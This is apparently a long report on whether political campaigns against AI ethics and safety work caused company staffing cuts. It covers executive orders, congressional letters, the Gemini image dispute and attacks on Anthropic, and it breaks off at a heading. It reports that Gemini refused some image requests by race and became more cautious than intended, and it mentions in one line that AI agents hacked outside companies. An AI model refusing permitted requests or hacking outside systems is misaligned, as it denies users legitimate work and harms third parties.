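# Political backlash against AI ethics and safety work, and its effect on company safety staffing

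## Which staff, which backlash, and what would show an influence

Since about 2022, politicians, investors and activists, most of them on the American right, have accused people who work on AI ethics and safety of building left-wing politics into products, censoring the public or spreading baseless fear. Over the same period, large technology companies closed, shrank, renamed or rebuilt many of the teams that do this work. The attacks may have caused the cuts, but the companies were also laying off staff in every department and racing to catch up with ChatGPT, and either of those pressures could have led to the same job losses.

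In this report, "backlash" means an organised public or official attack on political grounds. It excludes technical and commercial criticism, such as an engineer's argument that a fairness test measures the wrong thing or a manager's complaint that safety reviews are too slow.

### Three kinds of staff

Responsible AI teams, also called AI ethics teams, look for unfairness, discrimination and other social harms in AI products. A typical task is fairness testing, which *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) defines as checking whether a system produces systematically different outcomes for different social groups. For example, *Tech Industry Tried Reducing AI Bias* (Associated Press, 2025) reports that Google's image tools portrayed dark skin badly, and that doctors had used the standard scale of skin tones for white dermatology patients.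 Google replaced it with a scale by the Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk, and the tools improved.

Trust and safety teams write and enforce the rules on what users may post or generate with a chatbot. According to NPR's *State Department to deny visas to fact checkers and others, citing 'censorship'* (2025), their purpose is to prevent abuse, fraud, illegal content and other harmful behaviour online. Their tasks include finding and removing images of child sexual abuse.

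Frontier safety teams at the developers of the most capable models study misuse, loss of control and whether models do what their makers intend. Before a release, such a team might test whether a model gives a novice real help towards building a biological weapon. Many developers have written this kind of work into published protocols. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such protocols, and four more joined later.

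Diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) departments do none of this work. They deal with whom a company hires, promotes and pays, and a company can close one without changing its models. The Associated Press distinguishes the two, reporting that companies first retreated from workplace DEI and then faced "a second reckoning" over fairness work in their products. President Trump's Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, which the Federal Register printed as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), combines them. It gives DEI a special meaning "in the AI context" that covers a model's outputs, such as the race and sex of the people in generated pictures. At the signing, Trump also complained about hiring, saying that AI companies under his predecessor "had to hire all woke people", according to The Verge. *Diversity and Inclusion in AI* (2025), a survey of practitioners that criticizes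 the retreat, also groups the two. It reports cuts to "DEI and responsible AI programs" and attributes them to "economic or political pressures", without saying which.

### Why critics treat them as one, and why the evidence cannot

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who also sat on Meta's board, published a manifesto in favour of faster technological development. Axios, in *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), quotes the manifesto's list of names for a "mass demoralization campaign" that he thought had run for six decades. The list includes "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics". The grouping makes some sense for an investor, since all three kinds of staff can delay or restrict a product. Job titles also overlap. Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people in and around responsible AI work for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*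 (2023), and found that some of the ethics workers worked in trust and safety teams.

The research communities behind the jobs are much further apart. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 conference papers by keyword and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors from the same camp. But about half of the authors with two or more papers had used keywords from both fields, so the division is less sharp than that figure suggests. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to score how far 3,555 papers engaged with the other field, and classed 95.4% as disengaged. Some of this is normal, since most specialised papers don't discuss neighbouring fields. Both studies also measure publications, not company staff. Still, their findings make it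 unlikely that a company could replace one group with the other.

If a company closes a fairness team of thirty and hires thirty people to test for catastrophic risks, a count of its "safety staff" shows no change, though the company has abandoned one kind of work. Counting teams can mislead in the opposite direction, because the work can spread through a company while the team that began it disappears. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of practitioners and found that responsible AI work became more professional from 2023 on, with specialised posts and regular procedures, in the same period that well-known teams closed. This finding calls for some caution because five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research and interview studies mostly reach people who still have the job.

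### Three charges

One charge is that ethics work builds progressive politics into products. The strongest evidence for it is a real failure at Google. The company's own research had shown that its image generator favoured lighter-skinned people and men when asked to depict various professions, so Google added a correction before releasing the tool in its Gemini chatbot. The correction went too far, and users who asked for the American founding fathers got pictures of men who appeared to be Black, Asian and Native American. Google apologised and withdrew the feature for a time. A year later, Vice President JD Vance was still citing the episode at a summit in Paris, the Associated Press reported. Alondra Nelson, a former science adviser to President Biden, pointed out to the AP that anyone who complains of ideological bias in AI has accepted that AI can be biased, which fairness researchers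 had been arguing for years. Accepting the charge would therefore be a reason to test AI differently, and perhaps to test it more.

Critics also charge that moderation is censorship. By June 2023 Andreessen had applied this charge to AI, writing "Don't let the thought police suppress A.I." in an essay quoted by Fortune (2023). In December 2025 the State Department applied it to individual workers. An internal memo told consular officers to check whether applicants for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners, had worked in content moderation, fact-checking or trust and safety. Officers were to seek a refusal if they found that an applicant had been "complicit in" censoring protected speech in the United States. Alice Goguen Hunsberger, who has done trust and safety work at OpenAI, objected, telling NPR that the field includes protecting children and stopping fraud.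 Such a rule can shrink a team even if the company has not decided to cut staff.

Critics who make the alarmism charge say that warnings about dangerous AI help the companies that already lead the market, because heavy regulation would keep smaller rivals out. Andreessen's firm, a16z, describes an alliance of "baptists", idealists who believe they are protecting the public, and "bootleggers", opportunists who are protecting market share. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused the developer Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. This charge is about lobbying, so a company could answer it by dropping its support for a bill while keeping all its safety researchers.

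In practice the charges overlap. 404 Media covered Sacks's attack, a reply to an essay about the dangers of AI, in an article on Anthropic's assurances to the administration that its AI was not "woke". In September, *This is Trust & Safety 2.0* (Sacks, 2026) described a proposal to place outside safety evaluators inside AI companies as a plan for "unfireable EA minders" who would introduce a subtler censorship. EA stands for effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funded much of the early work on AI risk. In that post, Sacks combined the complaints about lobbying and moderators and applied them to people doing frontier safety work inside companies.

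### What can happen to a team

A team's closure is the easiest outcome to see. In August 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) reported the end of the team that assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models. Dismissals affect named people and may leave their team in place. For example, OpenAI fired safety researchers that October over an alleged breach of trust, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

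Other outcomes are less visible. Under a hiring freeze, nobody loses a job, but the team shrinks as people leave. Relocation moves a team to another part of the company. Blueprint for Free Speech reports in *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* that Google moved its 90-person AI responsibility team out of its research laboratory DeepMind and into global affairs. Headcount stays the same, but the worry is that the team will lose access to the models and independence from the people who manage the company's public relations. Loss of rank often comes with a move. For example, the head of the team may now report to a vice president instead of the chief executive, or may still advise against a launch but no longer be able to stop it.

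A headcount would miss a change of remit, in which staff keep their jobs and titles but are given different work. In the clearest example, the standards branch of the US Commerce Department removed references to fairness, safety and "responsible AI" from its invitation to outside researchers and added "reducing ideological bias", according to a document the Associated Press obtained.

### How an attack could reach a staffing decision

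The simplest way for political backlash to influence staffing is for an official to tell a company to get rid of a team. There should then be a letter, a transcript or a witness as evidence.

Executive Order 14319 puts financial pressure on vendors by allowing federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke these principles and didn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the vendor pays to remove the model. The text in the Federal Register contains no instruction about staff. A nervous vendor might close its fairness team, or it might enlarge the team, since somebody has to show the government that the model is neutral, and vendors can use evaluations and other documents to disclose any ideological judgments.

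Investigations are expensive and distracting even when they lead to no penalty. In March 2025 the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and ten other companies about past efforts to "advance equity" in AI. A subpoenaed company pays lawyers to read its ethics staff's email, and its executives may come to see the team as a source of embarrassing documents.

Anticipatory compliance means changing course before anyone has asked. When Trump's order came out, Google and Microsoft did not comment publicly, according to Value the Markets, in *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government*, while the civil rights advocate Alejandra Montoya-Boyer said companies were "already capitulating" to the administration's other directives. This route is the hardest to document because there is no demand to find, so researchers look for indirect signs, such as a team dropping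 "fairness" from its name. Such a change is weaker evidence than it looks, because teams may avoid the word for other reasons. One ethics worker told Ali and colleagues, in a study published in 2023, that she very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams because the words were "loaded". She talked about making a better product instead, as a matter of office diplomacy.

The backlash serves as political cover when leaders already want a cut and the political climate gives them a respectable reason for it or makes the criticism easier to bear. Axios warned of something similar in 2023, writing that Andreessen's argument "could provide cover" for people who judge risks badly. In such cases, the backlash affects how a company announces a cut and perhaps when it makes one, but has much less effect on whether it makes one.

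### What else could explain the same cuts

Cost cutting is the obvious alternative explanation to political backlash. Fortune (2023) reported in March of that year that technology companies had turned to efficiency in 2022 and that AI ethics research was among the first things they cut. *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns*, in Information Age, reports that dozens of ethics staff lost their jobs, out of tens of thousands of layoffs. That small share is little evidence that ethics teams were spared, because a loss of dozens would be enormous if the teams had only dozens of members to begin with.

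Competition increased after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the Associated Press describes pressure on companies like Google to be less cautious and "catch up". Companies were already putting launches ahead of ethics work before then. The ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed met little hostility, but launch dates took priority, and managers rewarded what they could measure in revenue or users. Under those priorities, a team that can only delay a launch is in a weak position when the launch becomes urgent.

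Some of these companies also reorganise almost continuously. An intern in the same study had three bosses in three months. When Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in 2023, it said that its product teams now had their own people accountable for its AI principles (quoted in Fortune, 2023). An explanation like this can be checked by looking for the posts elsewhere in the company.

Staff lose their jobs over internal disputes even without political pressure. These disputes usually begin with a research paper, a complaint or a conversation with outsiders, and they affect individual employees.

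A staffing cut is hard to classify when it may reflect the owner's convictions. Elon Musk cut Twitter's ethical AI team less than a week after taking over as chief executive in the autumn of 2022. According to Fortune, the team had known he intended to do so and had hurried to publish months of research before he arrived. Some of that research concerned political bias, the subject conservatives complained about most. Musk shared many of the critics' opinions, so the cut is consistent with the backlash, but his own beliefs could explain it without any outside pressure.

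Automation is another possible reason for cuts to trust and safety staff. Meta has been replacing human moderators with AI systems, and employees cited in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) say some of the remaining teams have two-thirds or half of their former staff. Meta responds that its newer systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than people do when enforcing its rules.

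Each of these explanations leads one to expect a different pattern of cuts.

| Cause | When cuts should come | Which teams should suffer | Which companies should cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct demand | Soon after the demand | Those the official named | Those that received it |
| Threat to contracts | Around bids and renewals | Those that shape what models say | Sellers to the government |
| Cost of investigations | After a subpoena or hearing | Those whose files investigators want | Those under investigation |
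| Anticipatory compliance | After an election or a rival's punishment | Those with politically exposed names; renaming is likely | Those with most to lose, attacked or not |
| Political cover | When a cut was due anyway | Those that leaders already disliked | Any, with political talk in the announcement |
| Cost cutting | During general layoffs | All that earn no revenue, recruiters included | Those under pressure from investors |
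| Competition | After November 2022, near launches | Those able to delay a release | Those trying to catch up |
| Reorganisation | With a new executive or structure | Neighbouring teams too; posts reappear elsewhere | Any |
| Internal dispute | After a complaint, paper or leak | Individuals more than teams | The one with the dispute |
| Owner's convictions | On a takeover or a change of mind | Those the owner has criticised | That owner's companies only |
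| Automation | When the new system starts work | Reviewers of routine cases | Large platforms |

Timing is the weakest of the three tests. Musk's takeover of Twitter, the release of ChatGPT and a wave of layoffs all fell within a few months of 2022 and 2023, so a cut from that winter fits several rows of the table. Timing can still rule out a cause, since an order signed in July 2025 can't explain why a team closed in 2023. Comparing teams inside one company is a stronger test. If executives fear the charge of "woke AI", the fairness team should shrink while the people testing for cyberattacks keep their jobs, whereas if they only want to save money, both are at risk. The same logic applies across companies, where government contractors can be compared with companies that sell nothing to the state, but that test needs many more cases and some statistics.

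### An invented case

Suppose a company called Harrow Systems sells office software and a chatbot and employs 40,000 people. At a congressional hearing on 4 March, committee members read out emails from Harrow's fairness team, 18 people who test the chatbot. On 6 April, Harrow lays off 4,000 employees, including the whole fairness team. A spokesman says the company is streamlining, while newspapers report that it gave in to the committee.

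A but-for cause is a factor without which the company would have decided differently, while a contributing cause adds weight to a decision it might have made anyway. Courts use formal versions of these ideas when they examine motive, but the ordinary meanings are enough for Harrow.

The first thing to check is what happened to similar teams. Harrow laid off a tenth of its staff, but layoffs are seldom spread evenly across teams. If the company had 50 teams that earned no revenue and closed 35 of them, a team of this kind had a 70% chance of closing even without a hearing, and the newspapers have very little evidence that the hearing mattered. If Harrow had closed only two of the 50, including the team from the hearing, it would be reasonable to suspect that the hearing played a part.

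Harrow's planning papers would show more about whether the hearing influenced the closure. Suppose its finance staff gave every team points for cost, duplicated work and distance from revenue, and the company closed each team with more than 60. The fairness team had 55 in February, before the hearing. In March the company's chief lawyer added 8 points for "political exposure", which brought the score to 63, and the company closed the team. Without the hearing the team would have survived, so the hearing was a but-for cause. If the February score had been 66, the same 8 points would have brought it to 74. The hearing would then have contributed, because it influenced the people who decided, but the team would have closed anyway. If the score had been 66 in February and nobody had changed it afterwards, it would be a coincidence that the closure followed the hearing.

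In the version that starts at 55, the layoff was also a but-for cause, because without it there would have been no limit of 60 points to cross. One decision can have several but-for causes, so Harrow could prove that it had to save money without showing that politics made no difference.

Whether the hearing was a but-for cause also depends on which decision is in question. If the team would have closed in September anyway, the hearing was a but-for cause of the April date but only a contributing cause of the closure. If Harrow would otherwise have kept six of the 18 jobs, the hearing was a but-for cause of the loss of those six and only a contributing cause of the loss of the other 12.

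Harrow's own account could overstate or understate the backlash's influence. With an untouched score of 66, its chief executive might still write to the committee that the company had ended the programme out of respect for members' concerns, and so gain political credit for a budget decision. With a score of 55 and the lawyer's 8 points, the chief executive might instead describe the decision as streamlining, to avoid upsetting employees and customers.

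Outsiders rarely see a list like Harrow's, so they have to rely on what is publicly visible. Microsoft's closure of its ethics and society team broadly resembles the invented case, except that there was no hearing. Platformer reported in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* that the closure came during layoffs of 10,000 people, while the company's Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules, stayed open. Microsoft said that the closed team had fewer than ten members and that the company was spending more on responsibility work overall. Testing that second claim would require knowing how many people in the product teams did such work before the layoffs and how many did a year later.

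## What the campaigns demanded and what power they had

The campaigns against AI ethics and safety work produced posts, letters, orders and memos. The early critics had little power beyond their audience, while the later ones controlled federal contracts. Connecting any of these documents to a staffing decision requires knowing whether its author asked for a change in staff and what a company risked by refusing.

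### The manifesto and the Gemini images

Marc Andreessen published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" on Substack and his venture capital firm's website on 16 October 2023. He expects AI to cure illnesses and stop pandemics, so he regards delay as a cause of preventable deaths, which he calls "a form of murder", as 404 Media reported. Most of the twelve names he gives to the "demoralization campaign" against technology concern the environment or corporate responsibility, such as "sustainability" and "stakeholder capitalism". He wrote that his enemies were "not bad people—but rather bad ideas". He did not ask any company to dismiss anyone.

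Andreessen could refuse to fund a start-up, and he had a seat on Meta's board. Axios noted at the time that Meta employed a large trust and safety workforce and that Andreessen's firm had a written code of ethics. A single director cannot order layoffs, though he can argue for them in private. The manifesto included no deadline or penalty, so it could affect staffing only by persuading the people who ran companies.

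No single person or group started the Gemini dispute of February 2024. Google launched the chatbot's image feature at the start of the month. By 23 February it had stopped Gemini from drawing people, according to the company's public explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). In between, users circulated pictures of a Black George Washington and of racially diverse soldiers in Hitler's army. Gemini had also refused equivalent requests for pictures of only white people, according to *Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers with Gemini AI bias* (Hetzner, 2024).

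Critics of the pictures soon began to attack Google employees too. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes a rival chatbot, wrote that Jack Krawczyk, Gemini's product lead, was "a big part of why Google's AI is so racist and sexist". Krawczyk had made his X account private the day before. Fox Business' *Google Gemini backlash exposes comments from employees on Trump* reported that his old posts had gone viral and that videos and comments from other Google employees had resurfaced. Musk blamed Krawczyk in his post but did not ask Google to fire him. Even this attack, the most personal in the dispute, was aimed at someone outside the ethics and safety teams.

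None of these critics had legal power over Google, but they could damage its reputation. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the bias was "completely unacceptable" and promised "structural changes", better launch procedures and "robust evals and red-teaming", as Michigan Public (2024) reported. The evals and red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its faults) would require more testing work. "Structural changes" could mean anything from a new reporting line to dismissals.

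### The January order and the House letters

In January 2025, the month he returned to office, Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14319* describes this as a policy goal that Trump put into practice six months later through federal purchasing. Companies could learn from the phrase what the new government disliked, but not what would happen to them if their models failed to comply.

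The government's complaint covered much ordinary fairness work. In April 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that Biden's AI policies had promoted "social divisions and redistribution in the name of equity". The administration declined an interview with the Associated Press but supplied examples of what he meant. One was a sentence from a Biden-era research strategy that many responsible AI teams could have written about their own work. It warned that AI systems without proper controls can worsen "inequitable or undesirable outcomes".

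Congress had meanwhile opened an inquiry. On 13 March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, asked 16 companies, including Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, for their communications with the Biden administration about content moderation. He said he wanted to learn whether officials had "coerced or colluded with" AI companies to censor speech, according to Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The request went back five years and covered messages about limiting "harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination", according to Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration*.

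Engadget and the Associated Press both called these documents subpoenas, but they were letters. The House Judiciary Committee's *Letters* page has an entry for each of the 16 companies on that date, and none uses the word "subpoena". The page does use the word for documents that Jordan sent to eight technology companies on 26 February, about censorship by foreign governments, and for one he sent to Alphabet on 6 March. Goba (2025), in *House Republicans subpoena Google and YouTube parent*, reported the 6 March subpoena from the documents. Like the letters, that subpoena concerned contacts with the executive branch, which may explain the confusion.

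A subpoena puts more pressure on a company than a letter, which is only a request. A subpoena is a legal order, and a company that defies one risks being held in contempt of Congress. Five of the 16 companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft) were already under subpoena in the foreign censorship inquiry. For the other eleven, including Anthropic and OpenAI, the index shows only the letter.

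A letter from this committee can still lead to a subpoena. Jordan wrote to the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation, on 23 April 2026, subpoenaed it on 20 May and threatened it with contempt on 25 June. In March 2026 he also sent letters about subpoenas to ten technology companies, including OpenAI and xAI, though the index does not give the subject. Company lawyers would therefore have taken the 2025 letters seriously.

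Jordan asked for records of past dealings with the government, and a company could comply by handing over its files. Closing a fairness team would not have made those files quicker to find. If the inquiry led to job cuts, it is more likely because executives did not want to create more such files. Evidence of that motive would have to come from inside a company.

### The July order and its purchasing rules

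Executive Order 14319, signed on 23 July 2025, backed complaints about "woke" AI with a threat to federal contracts. Trump said at the signing that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models (Michigan Public, 2025). The threat was serious because the federal government is the technology industry's biggest customer (Axios, *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, 2025).

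The text printed in the Federal Register is narrower than the speech. Trump accepts that the government should be slow to regulate AI models sold on the private market. The rules cover only language models that agencies buy, so a developer with no federal customers has nothing to lose under them. Trump supports his complaint with three examples and names no company. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but accepted the same request for other races. A third answered that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

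The neutrality rule also leaves vendors considerable room. It forbids developers to "intentionally encode" partisan or ideological judgments, which seems to exclude a political slant that a model picked up from its training data by accident. It also exempts judgments that the user asked for or can readily find out about. A vendor may therefore disclose its system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation, and argue that users can inspect any judgment in it. The order directs the officials writing the detailed guidance to avoid "over-prescription" and let vendors comply in different ways.

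That guidance came three weeks late, on 11 December 2025, from Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to request at least four things from anyone selling them a language model:

- an acceptable use policy, which separates appropriate from inappropriate uses;
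- a model, system or data card, which summarises training, known risks and test scores;
- tutorials or similar resources for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the two principles.

An agency that wants more can ask what the vendor did in training to affect the accuracy of answers, which outputs its filters block and how it uses red-teaming to find bias. It can also ask for the results of bias tests, and whether the vendor changed the model to comply with non-federal rules, such as those of a US state or a foreign country. Vought's example of a bias test is paired prompts on political topics. A tester might use the same wording to ask a chatbot to praise a Republican senator and then a Democratic one, and compare the answers.

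Agencies must make the relevant requirements "material" to the contract, which gives them grounds to terminate it for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures, and they should add the terms to an existing contract, where practicable, before extending it. The guidance is not binding for national security systems, although Vought encourages agencies to apply it there. It expires after two years unless his office renews it.

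Vought asked for nothing about vendors' staff. He left out the order's phrase "such as DEI" when he quoted its neutrality principle. Responsible AI and trust and safety teams produce much of the documentation he listed. A vendor that had just dismissed the people who run bias tests would find it harder to answer an agency's questions.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, then tried to turn the principles into a standard contract clause. Its first draft, from March 2026, would have subjected contractors to unannounced government checks of their AI systems for bias and ideological neutrality, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. The draft also restored the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma. A contractor that lost its contract for violating the principles would have paid to remove the system,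 without first getting the "reasonable period to cure" that Trump's order allows.

Contractors objected, and in June the GSA published a milder version, which Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) compares with the first. The revised draft keeps the two principles but drops the mention of diversity. A contractor would pay removal costs, up to a cap, only if it received a specific written notice and failed to fix the problem. The GSA invited comments until August. Almost a year after the order, the government was still negotiating the penalty for violating it, so a company that cut a team in the summer of 2025 for fear of losing contracts did so before the details of that penalty were set.

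### The attacks on Anthropic

By autumn 2025 the administration's allies were also targeting Anthropic, a developer that warned about its own technology. On 14 October David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, responded to a post by Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy. Clark had shared his essay "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", in which he said he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading, according to Lee (2025), in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*. Pietsch reported that Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering and said it was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he thought was hurting start-ups.

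Sacks implied a demand that Anthropic stop encouraging states to regulate AI, but he did not ask for anyone's removal and attached no penalty. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Within a week, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had rebutted the charges and aligned himself with Vice President Vance, and the investor Reid Hoffman had defended the company, according to Nolan (2025), *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. The conflict became more serious in February 2026, when Trump and Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, published posts about Anthropic that later became evidence in court.

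In September 2026 a memo against effective altruism began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and reported on it in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. The author was a political adviser to Trump who wrote it with him in mind but did not work at the White House, so the memo was not an official document. The adviser claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The shrimp refer to the movement's interest in animal welfare. The memo also brought up abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds", without tying any of them directly to Amodei.

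The memo names Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, as part of the movement's network. Its section "The Anthropic knot" mentions that Daniela's husband once led a philanthropy dedicated to AI safety. She told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the movement's label, and her brother has insisted in interviews that he is not a member. The memo's theory also does not explain why Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who run or chair competing developers, had called for slower AI development that same month. They were reacting to incidents in which AI agents had hacked outside companies.

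Curi and Caputo add that Silicon Valley figures and Democrats also criticise effective altruism. Their evidence about Democrats is a quotation from one unnamed donor, a technology entrepreneur who has invested in an AI company. The donor called the movement's beliefs "crazy" and dangerous and dismissed its claims about AI safety. Because the donor has money at stake, the quotation is weak evidence about Democrats in general, but it does show that the movement has critics beyond Trump's supporters.

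The two reporters also write that the White House and its allies think Anthropic has "too many Biden-era liberals, Democrats and strange Californians". This is the closest these campaigns come to objecting to a company's workforce, but the complaint is about employees' politics, whatever their jobs. The memo could not penalise Anthropic either. Any harm was most likely to be commercial, since the company was preparing to go public and investors had reason to worry about a hostile government.

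### The critics' case and the reply

The critics were right about Gemini's pictures, and Google agreed with them. Raghavan called the images "embarrassing and wrong." He said that the correction for variety made no exception for requests where variety made no sense, and that over time the model had become far more cautious than its makers intended. The correction strengthens the critics' case because employees deliberately chose how the product should depict people, whereas a skew in training pictures can arise without anyone choosing it. Users also could not see the instruction. The pollster Nate Silver argued more broadly that a handful of engineers at a company of Google's size can have too much power over what everyone else sees.

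Political slant also appears in text. Researchers who give chatbots political questionnaires have often found that the answers lean left, though results vary with the model and the wording of the questions. Critics argue that a government paying for a chatbot may reasonably ask for one that treats both parties alike. Some critics attribute the slant to the workforce. Former Google employees who spoke to Block and Reingold (2024) for *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* blamed the company's devotion to diversity programmes.

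That last step is the weakest. A chatbot can lean left because of the text it learned from or the preferences of the people who rated its answers, so a measured lean does not show that an ethics team put it there. Former employees can describe an atmosphere, but it could exist alongside an ordinary failure of testing. *AI Could Never Be 'Woke'* (Salvaggio, 2025) argues that Google overcorrected for skewed data and tested the result poorly. If the culture was at fault, Google needed different people, but if the testing was at fault, it needed more of the people it already had.

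The broader reply is that correcting unfairness is a matter of accuracy and does not favour a party. The Associated Press lists cases from before and after the first chatbots. Self-driving cars had trouble detecting pedestrians with darker skin, which is a mistake by anyone's standard. Police wrongfully arrested Black men because of false face recognition matches. In 2019, during Trump's first term, government scientists concluded that facial recognition performed unevenly by race, gender and age.

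The reply works less well for pictures of imaginary people. If a user asks for someone walking a dog, there is no correct answer about what race that person should be. The developer can copy the proportions in its training data, copy those of some country's population or show every group equally often, and each option is a value judgment. Google's stated reason for variety was commercial, since it has users all over the world. Leaving the model's output unadjusted is also a choice, and the results sometimes fail the critics' own test of truthfulness. In one study that the Associated Press cites, image generators asked for a surgeon produced a white man about 98% of the time, far above the real share.

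Salvaggio goes further and argues that no AI system can be free of ideology, which makes the order's demand for neutrality impossible to meet. But his argument also applies to the adjustments made by fairness teams on his own side. If those carry ideology too, the public has a fair claim to know about them. The two sides disagree less about disclosure than they seem to, because the order itself accepts disclosure as a form of compliance.

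### Sorting the demands

The documents asked for changes in three areas: what models produce, how companies behave and, in a few cases, which people they employ.

| Campaign | Model outputs | Company conduct | People or teams named | Power behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifesto, October 2023 | None | Stop holding technology back | None | Andreessen's investments and board seat |
| Gemini dispute, February 2024 | Accurate historical images, no refusals by race | Change a culture built on diversity programmes, for some critics | Jack Krawczyk, a product manager | Damage to Google's reputation |
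| January 2025 order | No "ideological bias" | None | None | No stated penalty for companies |
| House letters, March 2025 | None | Hand over communications with Biden's officials | None | A possible subpoena |
| July 2025 order and guidance | Truthfulness and neutrality | Disclose instructions and tests | None | Loss of contracts, removal costs |
| Sacks's post, October 2025 | None | Stop promoting state regulation (implied) | Jack Clark, whose post he answered | Influence in the White House |
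| Memo, September 2026 | None | None stated | Dario and Daniela Amodei | Influence on Trump and on investors |

The demands about outputs carried the strongest penalties, and a vendor could meet them by changing a model's instructions and publishing its tests. The campaigns named three executives and a product manager, none of whom belonged to a fairness, moderation or frontier safety team. None of the seven campaigns formally demanded that a company close such a team. In a December 2025 visa memo, the State Department told consular officers to look for experience in trust and safety. The memo came closer to targeting safety workers than any of the campaigns did, but it was an instruction to government staff, not to companies.

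If the backlash led to job cuts, it was probably because executives guessed at what the critics wanted. Responsible AI teams were most at risk from such guesses because the order treats parts of their subject, such as unconscious bias, as ideology.

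## Team closures from 2019 to 2024

Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon closed or broke up their best-known ethics teams before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, so his orders cannot have caused those decisions. Earlier political pressure might have caused them, and in the first case it clearly did, although that pressure came from the left.

### Google's advisory council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced a panel of eight outsiders to advise it on difficult questions about AI, such as facial recognition and fairness. The members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the former diplomat William Burns and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank (Walker, 2019, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*).

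Google created the council partly because of an earlier employee revolt, according to Kowitt's *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with 'Anti-LGBTQ' Views Off A.I. Council* (2019). Staff had objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for software that analyses drone images, and Google had then let the contract lapse and published AI principles. On 1 April 2019 employees published an open letter demanding James's removal. They called her "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" and cited her opposition to a bill against discrimination based on sexual orientation and gender identity. Nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outsiders signed their petition, according to Common Dreams' *Worker Power Wins* (2019). On 4 April Google ended the council, saying it could not work as intended "in the current environment".

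James (2019), in *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*, accused Google of giving in to "a rage mob". She thought "bigot" was an odd word for a 69-year-old black woman who had grown up fighting segregation. Her foundation had worried about reports that Google skewed its search results against conservatives, and she had taken the invitation to join its advisory panel as a sign that the company wanted to treat all views fairly. The petitioners thought her record on gay and transgender rights disqualified her from advising on fairness. The two sides disagreed about whether such a panel should represent the range of public opinion or only people who share its aims.

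Google probably would not have ended the council without the petition, which demanded in writing that a named member be removed. Google acted within days. Other problems may have contributed. The economist Alessandro Acquisti had already declined his seat, writing that he did not think the council was "the right forum". Another member, Dyan Gibbens, ran a company that develops autonomous systems for the defence industry, which was also controversial, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's AI council faces blowback over a conservative member*. The petitioners wanted only one member removed, but Google abolished the whole council, though no employee lost a job.

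### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

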